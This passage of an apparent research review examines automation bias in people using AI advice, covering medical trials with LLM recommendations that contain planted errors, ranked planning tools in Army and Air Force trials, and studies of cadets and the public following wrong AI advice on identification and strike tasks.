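Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and rated each task by how hard the advice was to check. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was difficult to verify, whereas researchers who study people and machines had usually thought it occurs only when someone has several tasks at once. They concluded that the bias seems to depend on the mental load of the decision. This would help explain why a radiologist with nothing else to do might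 follow a wrong category suggested by software, which is hard to explain by divided attention.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. Advice that is hard to check also usually concerns a problem that is hard to solve alone, so some of the errors might have happened without the software.

People can fail to check even when they have the means. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) studied people who could verify a prescription's safety in drug references. Those whose software gave medication alerts checked less, and less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

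If Lyell and Coiera are right, a longer ranked list could make automation bias worse by giving the operator more to compare. Verifying five plans, each with its own fuel, timing and risks, takes much more work than checking whether one plan meets its requirements.

For an earlier and broader review, *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt screened 13,821 papers from many fields and kept 74. Most research showed that computer advice in medicine improved overall performance, but the software also introduced new errors. By combining the few medical studies with suitable comparisons, the reviewers estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A doctor who would be wrong in 40% of cases without advice would therefore be wrong in about 50% with wrong advice. This effect is much smaller than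 the mammography figures seem to imply, partly because it compares wrong advice with no advice.

The review's evidence on experience was mixed. According to the summary in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, people rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with the technology can also make them doubt their instincts and accept wrong advice. The mammography results fit the first pattern but don't test the second, because nobody had used the system before.

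Other medical studies have found lower error rates than the mammography experiment. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites one in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for wrong computer advice in 6% of cases. That figure seems to count all cases, including those where the advice was right, so it isn't an estimate of *b*. A study cited in *Black Box Warning* comes closer to estimating *b*. When software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from a heart tracing, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

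People may also check a system less carefully when its accuracy stays constant. The standard evidence is a flight-simulation study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people controlled an aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions. For some of them, the software detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

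The steadiness of the software's performance seems to have mattered as well as its accuracy, because the constant group included people whose software was consistently poor. This result is often understood to mean just that accurate software makes people careless. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well. The experiment measured omission errors, not commission errors, so it is weak evidence about ranked lists. Varying the accuracy can make people more watchful only if they notice the change, and someone who seldom learns whether a choice was right may not notice.

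### Language models with planted errors

Older medical software usually gave a score, an alert or a short diagnosis. A language model can also write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident writing makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or conventional references. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers added errors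 to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

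These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed recommendations lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by about 29 points before adjustment, from 90.5% to about 62%. Doctors therefore still seem to have reached the right diagnosis in most cases with planted errors, unlike the inexperienced radiologists. Many may not have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

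As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI, so some of the difference may be help that the second group didn't receive. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that the course did not eliminate errors, but it can't show whether the course reduced them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial with planted errors, in which cues about the AI's accuracy raised doctors' scores by 7.6 percentage points.

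Doctors' confidence may be a poor guide to whether an AI has misled them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

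### A ranked list of five diagnoses

None of these experiments used a ranked list, but Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed their answers and had no time limit.

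One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis, or a list of five diagnoses ordered from most to least likely, with a short comment on each. The researchers did not correct the model's errors. The ranges in the table show how the rates differed between cases with sound explanations and cases with faulty ones.

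| What the radiologists saw | The model's first or only diagnosis was right | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The last column gives *b* for a ranked list with more than two entries, a format the army targeting experiment did not include. Radiologists given the list followed a wrong first entry more than twice as often as those given a single diagnosis followed a wrong diagnosis. Radiologists with the list also tended to follow correct advice less often. They were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than radiologists who had no AI, but the difference was not significant. The step-by-step argument improved accuracy by 12.2 points (p = .001).

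The list could have done harm because, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest, doctors who see five named possibilities may stop thinking of others. The correct diagnosis was first on the list in 13 cases, second in three, and missing from it in the other four.

In one example, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye and growths in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that begins inside the eye. Metastatic carcinoma was first on the list, which didn't include melanoma. The step-by-step answer gave a melanoma in the eye as the source of the cancer.

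The list may not have caused all of the errors. In the same example, an unaided doctor might also have written "metastatic cancer", which is close to the truth but would not have counted as fully correct. The first entry on the list was also wrong in seven cases, compared with five for the single diagnosis and four for the step-by-step argument. If the list's wrong first entries were more plausible, doctors would have followed them more often whatever the format. Counting how many unaided doctors gave the same wrong answers could settle part of this.

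Spitzer and colleagues still found that radiologists did worse with the list than with the step-by-step argument after adjusting for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right. But on the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists with the list scored 95.8%, compared with 94.0% for the step-by-step group and 89.6% for the single-diagnosis group. The high scores suggest that the model was right in most or all of those cases, so these cases show little about how people respond to a wrong first entry.

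The main result conflicts with the findings on army targeting aids, where wrong advice did the most damage when it came as a single recommendation. But the army aids' full list of targets and weapons always contained the right pairing, while GPT-4's list of five often left out the right diagnosis. GPT-4's comments may also matter. In the melanoma example, they described the first entry as the best fit and gave reasons why the others were less likely, so a doctor whose list had the right diagnosis second may have read an argument against it.

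The figures for following the first entry don't show how many doctors found the right answer in second place. At most 20–37% of answers could have been right when the first entry was wrong, and these would include diagnoses that doctors thought of themselves. No group saw the same five diagnoses in random order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ranking from that of the list's length, its comments or the diagnoses it left out.

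### Accurate advice that doctors did not use

Spitzer and colleagues also found that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its help. Doctors given the ranked list would have scored 65% by always choosing the first entry, but they chose a different diagnosis in 12–25% of the cases in which that entry was right.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine to use conventional resources either alone or with a language model. Median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources.

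The doctors may have failed to improve because they rejected good advice (algorithm aversion), because they asked the model poor questions, or both. The researchers had written a careful prompt for the model, while many of the doctors may have asked narrower questions and received less useful answers. A person given a ranked list doesn't have this problem, because the software gives its advice without being asked. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, treats algorithm aversion as a risk alongside automation bias.

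### From the clinic to military decisions

Doctors and military staff both make expert judgements from incomplete information, often in a hurry. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that automation bias is especially pronounced under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and when an interface encourages people to accept its output by default. All three conditions could apply to an officer choosing a target. But the medical trials allowed more time than such an officer might have. Doctors in Qazi's trial had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and those in Spitzer's had no time limit.

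The mammography experiment is a reason not to count on military experience to prevent these errors. Even radiologists with about 11 years of practice were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They probably also had better opportunities to learn from their mistakes than most targeting staff. A biopsy can show within days whether a suspicious growth is cancer, while a military team may never find out who was in a building it struck.

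A radiologist who is unsure can ask for another scan, and following an overly suspicious suggestion may be the safer mistake. Following the more alarming suggestion would be far more dangerous in targeting, where treating a doubtful object as hostile can kill someone.

Unlike a tumour, an enemy may try to deceive the software, using decoys or copying civilian movements to produce a wrong ranking. The software's past accuracy would then be a poor guide to its accuracy in the next battle. A good decoy might also deceive the operator, who would be more likely to accept the wrong first option and, even after rejecting it, less likely to find the right one.

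## Software that generates and ranks courses of action

A ranking of courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses, depends on a judgement about values as well as on predictions. One plan may be faster and another safer for civilians, so the staff must decide which matters more. No test can settle that choice, whereas a medical test can often show which of several diagnoses is right. An operator can be wrong to accept the top plan even if every prediction behind it is correct.

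### From a decision matrix to a ranked list

Staffs often compare plans with a decision matrix. They choose criteria, give each one a weight, and score each plan on each criterion, for example from 0 to 10, with higher scores being better. They then multiply each score by its criterion's weight and add the results to get a total for each plan.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 6 |
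| Own losses | 6 | 7 |
| Civilian risk | 4 | 7 |
| **Total with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2** | **7.1** | **6.5** |
| **Total with weights of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35** | **6.35** | **6.65** |

With the first set of weights, plan A scores (0.5 × 9) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × 4) = 7.1 and comes first. With the second set, plan B comes first, although only the weights have changed. If the weight on own losses stays at 0.3, the plans tie when speed has a weight of 0.4 and civilian risk 0.3.

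An operator who sees only the ranks "1" and "2" can't tell that the plans are 0.6 points apart, or that speed counted for two and a half times as much as civilian risk. Showing the totals would reveal the margin but not the weights. The scores may also be unreliable. With the first weights, plan A would lose its lead if its true speed score were 7.8 instead of 9.

Adding up scores also lets strength on one criterion make up for any weakness on another. A third plan with 10 for speed, 10 for own losses and 0 for civilian risk would total 8.0 with the first weights and beat both others. A staff can prevent this by setting a minimum score for each criterion before adding up the scores.

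Software can write the plans, estimate their scores by simulation, calculate the totals and sort the results. Setting the weights is harder to automate because commanders usually state their priorities in prose, as "commander's intent", which must be converted into numbers. If the software does this, the operator may never learn which weights it used.

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display that shows fighter pilots the ranked plans side by side, with each plan's expected success, compliance with mission objectives and risk. In one example, a plan with 60% compliance and 80% risk has a success rate of 40%. This is the average of 60% and 20% (100% minus the risk), so objectives and risk may have equal weight, but the pilot would have to work that out. Fighter pilots helped to develop the display, and the designers have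 yet to evaluate it with them.

### When staffs did the scoring themselves

Researchers working for the US Army were already testing computer aids for this kind of comparison around 1990. In *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support*, Fallesen, Carter and colleagues (1992) asked 14 pairs of officers to choose a plan for a division's attack and justify it. Some pairs worked however they liked, others followed nine set steps with worksheets, and the rest followed a similar procedure on a computer, with a spreadsheet for the matrix.

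Pairs of officers who took a structured approach, with either worksheets or a computer, justified their choices significantly better than pairs who worked however they liked. Using the computer did not further improve quality or significantly reduce the time taken, though the officers had only about two hours to learn it. The computer calculated correctly, whereas every pair with worksheets made at least one arithmetic error.

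The scores were less trustworthy. Thirteen of the 14 pairs settled on a plan earlier than the Army's procedure recommends, although five pairs later switched. The two plans barely differed on the objective criteria, and the pairs who had to fill in a matrix seemed to set the subjective scores so that the total favoured the plan they had already chosen, which made the total look like the reason for their choice.

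Software that supplies the scores would stop officers from doing this. It would also spare them the work of scoring, but they might have noticed a fault in a plan while doing that work. If officers could still edit the weights, they could often get the order they wanted, as the example with plans A and B shows.

Fallesen and colleagues doubted that a weighted sum suited plans whose parts interact and whose outcomes are uncertain. They thought officers did better when looking for reasons a plan might fail. An operator could examine a ranked list in the same way, provided the top-ranked plan gets the same scrutiny as the others. Several pilots in Layton's study did not give the computer's route that scrutiny.

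In another Army-sponsored project, aids seem to have made some choices worse. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues (1996) compared individuals and groups, with and without an intelligence aid and a wargaming aid. Participants had to work out whether an enemy tank army was in their sector and recommend attacking or defending. The aids helped individuals assess the situation more accurately and did not significantly slow decisions. But aided groups tended to recommend risky plans that were unlikely to succeed in the actual situation, and the accuracy of their assessments did not explain the aids' effect on their choices.

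This may or may not be automation bias. The groups could have followed something the aids suggested, or having an aid could have made them bolder. Some participants also did not use the aids, and Leddo and colleagues had to analyse them separately. The finding is a reason for caution about giving planning software to a group and expecting its members to correct one another, but it does not measure how often people accept a wrong first plan.

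### A language model as planner

People still did most of the planning in those experiments, but *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used a language model to write the plans. The system, built at the US Army Research Laboratory, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission, excerpts from military doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of the forces on each side. Within seconds, the system produced plans that assigned one command to every friendly unit.

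Researchers tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which a task force had to cross a river and seize an objective. For each version of COA-GPT, they generated five plans and simulated each one ten times. A plan gained ten points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten points for every friendly unit destroyed and every retreat over a bridge.

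This scoring rule gives the loss of a friendly unit the same weight as the destruction of an enemy one, so the two cancel out, and it leaves out civilians. The best version of COA-GPT scored nearly as well as a human expert, averaging 3.4% lower, even though COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units. The losses may have been higher partly because COA-GPT's units kept their first orders, while the expert could give new ones throughout the battle.

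The experiment did not test how commanders would choose among the plans, because the human feedback consisted of two fixed instructions that Goecks and Waytowich had written in advance, one of which told both aviation units to engage the enemy's aviation. In the full design, a commander would see several plans, pick one and refine it, but would get the simulation results only after approving it. Until then, the commander would have little to go on besides a map of each plan and the model's own description of it, which the prompt required to explain why the plan was feasible and acceptable.

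### The Air Force trials of 2025

The US Air Force has tested planning software with the people who might use it. Its trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), bring software developers together in Las Vegas with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle.

In the first trial, in April 2025, the software had to recommend which actions, from attack to rescue, were possible, permissible and desirable for a given person, vehicle or other object. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions. The software's errors were on a par with human errors. Henley does not explain how assessors decided which solutions were valid. Battle managers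 always worked without the tools first and then with them on similar problems, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed.

In the second trial, in July 2025, the software had to find the best available weapons for a target and rank them, and it often gave reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person reading all of one tool's solutions would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. The Tomahawk designers avoided ranking, but designers can't do so at this scale. Even if the software showed an unranked shortlist of ten, it would have to pick those ten from about 300.

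Claims about the tools' speed vary. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, which makes the software about 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times as fast. The two officers were probably measuring different things, and Claude's figure leaves out the time a person needs to check ten plans.

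Ohlund also said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Claude was blunter, saying the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

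An error like this could affect a whole list. If the software ignores cloud, the second and third plans may also rely on infrared weapons, so an operator who rejects the first is less likely to find a good alternative. The errors were also subtle, and noticing that a weapon doesn't suit the weather takes expertise. One participant, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, welcomed being made to think about satellites when he would normally have sent a reconnaissance aircraft, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. That lack of training would also make it harder for him to notice when the software misused those systems.

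In the third trial, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on complete plans, such as moving aircraft to a new base or protecting a drifting ship. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, reports that the software generated plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. It also reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said some of the software's output was "about 80% solutions" that needed more work, and that this had increased her trust in it.

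The gap between 97% and 48% probably exaggerates the software's advantage. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new material and a one-hour limit. The developers of the best tool had reformatted all the data so their software could read it. He also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The simulation did not fully include weather, and the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had solved the problem of infrared weapons and cloud.

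Still, the difference between 70% and 97% greatly affects the value of human checking. Suppose these figures applied to first-ranked plans and "valid" meant "right". The trusting operator described earlier, who accepts 98% of right top options and 70% of wrong ones, would raise accuracy from 70% to about 76% with the weaker tool but lower it from 97% to just under 96% with the stronger one. Checking the stronger tool's plans could be worthwhile anyway if the few bad ones were disastrous.

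### Longer chains in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force linked several tools in a trial called MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked weapons or other capabilities for each action, and the third built a full plan around each ranked pair of action and capability in turn.

Errors can build up along a chain of three tools. If each tool put the right option first 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73% of the time. An operator looking at a detailed plan may find it hard to see that the mistake was made two steps earlier, in the choice of action.

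Captain Adam Sochia said his team could complete five or six taskings with the software in about the time one had taken a week before. Ohlund later told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*). Neither account gives the share of plans that were viable or quotes an officer on unusable ones.

Another DASH trial followed in July 2026. Its tools again recommended actions against targets and generated plans, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions workload data but gives no figures for speed, the number of plans or their viability.

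### No figure for wrong first choices

None of the published accounts of these five trials reports how often people chose the software's first option when it was wrong, or rejected it when it was right. The Air Force may have data on both, since its researchers recorded operators' performance in the second trial.

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who works on the trials, said in the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together would outperform either alone. The figures from the third trial don't test this, because they compare plans made by software with plans made by people and don't include the quality of the plans that people chose with the software's help.

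Operators might also rely on the software differently in service than in the trials. In May 2026, their job was to find faults in the software while its developers sat behind them, so they probably checked more than they would on an ordinary shift. Distrust could also be a problem in service. The War Zone mentions an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter jets in which a pilot switched the assistant off because he believed it would endanger him.

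The second trial was close to the experiment needed to answer the question. It had trained staff, a realistic workload, ranked lists and software that was often wrong. If first-ranked options were invalid as often as the rest of that one company's recommendations, an hour with 20 problems would have included about six in which the first-ranked option was invalid. To measure automation bias, the assessors would have had to record which option people chose for each problem and give the same problems to a crew without the software.

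## Friend-or-foe identification by the public and by West Point cadets

Unlike the published accounts of the Air Force trials, an experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point shows how often people in military training followed wrong advice, though the choice they faced was much simpler. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 young members of the public who had done the same aircraft-identification task. When an AI gave wrong advice, the cadets followed it less than half as often as the public did. It is less clear why they followed it less, or whether the two groups were equally reluctant to accept correct advice.

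### One aircraft and two possible answers

Horowitz and Kahn designed the identification task for a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden. The first five of these ten were easier, and participants could still see enough to work out the right answer.

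Participants gave a first answer. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the experimenters described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

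The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so even an "extensively tested" adviser was right only about half the time, no better than guessing between two answers. Nothing in the description would have led participants to expect this.

Participants answered before seeing the advice, so they may have held to their answers more firmly than an operator who sees the software's choice first. The task may therefore understate automation bias.

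### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn ran their survey in 2022 in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about what the person had heard, used and programmed.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to rely on it.

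The percentages are predictions from a statistical model, and the top end of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. More seriously, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people ignored good and bad advice alike.

Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who had done poorly during practice, about half of the changes made after AI advice were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowledge of AI may therefore have helped these people decide when to follow the advice, but the result covers only part of the sample.

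People who misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who identified every one correctly. The better performers also paid more attention to how well the AI had been tested.

### Two sets of figures for the same mistakes

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course to do the task, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with everyone from the 2022 survey who had attended university and was 25 or younger.

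| Easier trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. The 18.2% and 8.3% come from a regression on only the 870 wrong-advice trials with complete data, which adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it. Leaving out the right-advice trials accounts for most of the difference between the two pairs of figures. If exactly half of each group's trials had wrong advice, the public's 143 mistakes would be 18% of its 796 wrong-advice trials (half of 1,592), and the cadets' 20 mistakes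 would be about 8% of theirs.

The higher pair better shows how people respond to wrong advice. The estimate for cadets is still imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) because they made few mistakes.

Even the higher figures leave out participants whose first answer was wrong and who then received the same wrong answer from the AI, because they already agreed with it. The figures therefore measure how often participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice, which is narrower than *b*, the chance of accepting wrong advice.

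### Why the aversion figures are doubtful

Rejecting correct advice can also cost lives, and Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988. They conclude that both the public and the cadets rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and that the cadets did no better than the public. But their count of rejections probably includes many people who agreed with the AI from the start.

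The paper describes keeping only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the published totals suggest that the analysis also included trials in which the AI agreed. Each person did five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions had AI advice, so 702 people would have produced about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice, and 236 cadets about 524. The published totals are close to that, at 1,592 and 516. They would have been about half as large if the analysis had included only disagreements.

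If half of the 1,592 trials had correct advice, 718 rejections would mean that the public rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. More likely, most of these people had the right answer from the start and kept it. By this method, a participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would be counted as showing algorithm aversion in about half of all trials, not far above the reported rates of 45.1% and 44.4%.

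The published figures therefore can't show that aversion was more common than bias, or that the two groups were equally averse. To find out, Kahn and colleagues could count how many participants refused to change a wrong first answer in trials where the AI's answer was right.

Even that count would not establish distrust of algorithms. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, people may keep an answer simply because they are confident in it. Both cadets and the public changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for the AI, which suggests that any reluctance to change was not specific to algorithms.

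### Whether training explains the cadets' results

All West Point cadets learn something about AI. Kahn and colleagues think this and other military training may have made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but say they can't prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), is a stronger claim, although the experiment did not train anyone. Horowitz told the outlet that the results suggest training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of training in the average military.

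Some evidence supports the training explanation. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested as when they did not, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, although it couldn't help anyone in this experiment.

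The regression is evidence against the idea that the cadets made fewer mistakes because they knew more about AI. Neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted mistakes, and adjusting for knowledge of AI hardly changed the gap between the groups. Some other part of a military education might still explain the gap.

Skill is another possible reason. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer, so it is reasonable for them to take an AI's advice. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five aircraft are too few to measure skill well. Nearly one in five people who guessed every time would get at least four right. Adjusting for the score therefore removes only part of the skill difference between the groups.

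The groups also differed in when and where they took part. Chatbots came into wide use between 2022 and 2025, and people who have seen one give made-up answers may be warier of AI advice. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. That is a reasonable defence of comparing how well the groups did the task, but a weaker one of comparing how much they trusted the adviser. The public sample came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country.

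A survey of American university students in the same year as the cadets would have avoided both problems. To test the effect of training itself, researchers could randomly assign cadets to take a course on automation bias before or after doing the task. The experiment would be useful because governments are already calling for such training.

Whatever caused the gap, it weakens one of Horowitz and Kahn's reasons for surveying the public. They saw no reason to expect ordinary people to differ at this task from the military personnel who would do it in service.

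### Random advice about simulated strikes

People deferred to machine advice much more often in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 135 undergraduates in the first and 423 Americans recruited online in the second. They saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

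When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. In the first, accuracy fell from 72.1% before the robot's advice to 53.8% after it disagreed, and in the second it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot disagreed in half of the trials, so accuracy over all trials fell by about half as much.

These rates are far higher than the public's 9.0% in the aircraft task, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. A comparable figure for the aircraft task has to be estimated. If half of the AI's advice was right, it contradicted about half of the first answers, and Kahn and colleagues' counts imply that the public changed their answers in somewhat over a quarter of those cases and cadets in about a fifth. The difference between the experiments is still large, but much smaller than the headline figures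 suggest.

One likely reason for the remaining difference is that participants in the drone task could no longer see the symbol, so they could check the robot's answer only against their memory. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. In the easier aircraft trials, people could work out the answer from the picture before any advice arrived, so they had better reason to keep it.

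The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants deferred to an animated humanoid 67.9% of the time and to a machine that showed its answer in a text box 65.1% of the time. In both experiments, the robot told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes.

Relying on random advice is automation bias by definition, because the advice is not accurate enough to justify any reliance. But the participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the advice was random. When there are two possible answers and the errors are unrelated, it makes sense for people to switch whenever the adviser seems more accurate than they are. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 85% of the time. They should then expect the robot to be right in about 69% of their disagreements. In the second experiment,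 participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given those ratings, deferring to the robot was reasonable, but participants were mistaken to rate an untested machine so highly.

Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than from "enemies" to "civilians". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might therefore be less susceptible to bad advice to do harm than to bad advice to hold back. They also say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that researchers should repeat it with people who have relevant expertise.

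### Soldiers who chose their own route

*Leading the Convoy*, a small study of convoy planning, compared 29 experienced soldiers from US special operations forces with 126 undergraduates. An automated tool and a human adviser recommended different routes, and participants could choose either of these or another route.

Significantly more of the soldiers chose a route of their own (p = .011). Fewer followed the automated tool, but that difference was not significant (p = .11). The soldiers also perceived less risk and found the task less demanding.

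This fits the idea that soldiers trust their own judgement more than civilians do, but age may also explain the difference, since the soldiers averaged 38 years old and the civilians 19. Choosing a third route does not show algorithm aversion, because the soldiers turned down a human's advice as well as the computer's, and they may have had good reasons. The result agrees with the much larger experiments on Israeli personnel described earlier, which are better evidence of aversion.

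Young cadets can also be quite easy to influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. After they chose, their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

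Thirty of the 62 participants changed their choice after the assistant's advice. The share who changed was similar for the robot assistant (49%) and the human one (48%). When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

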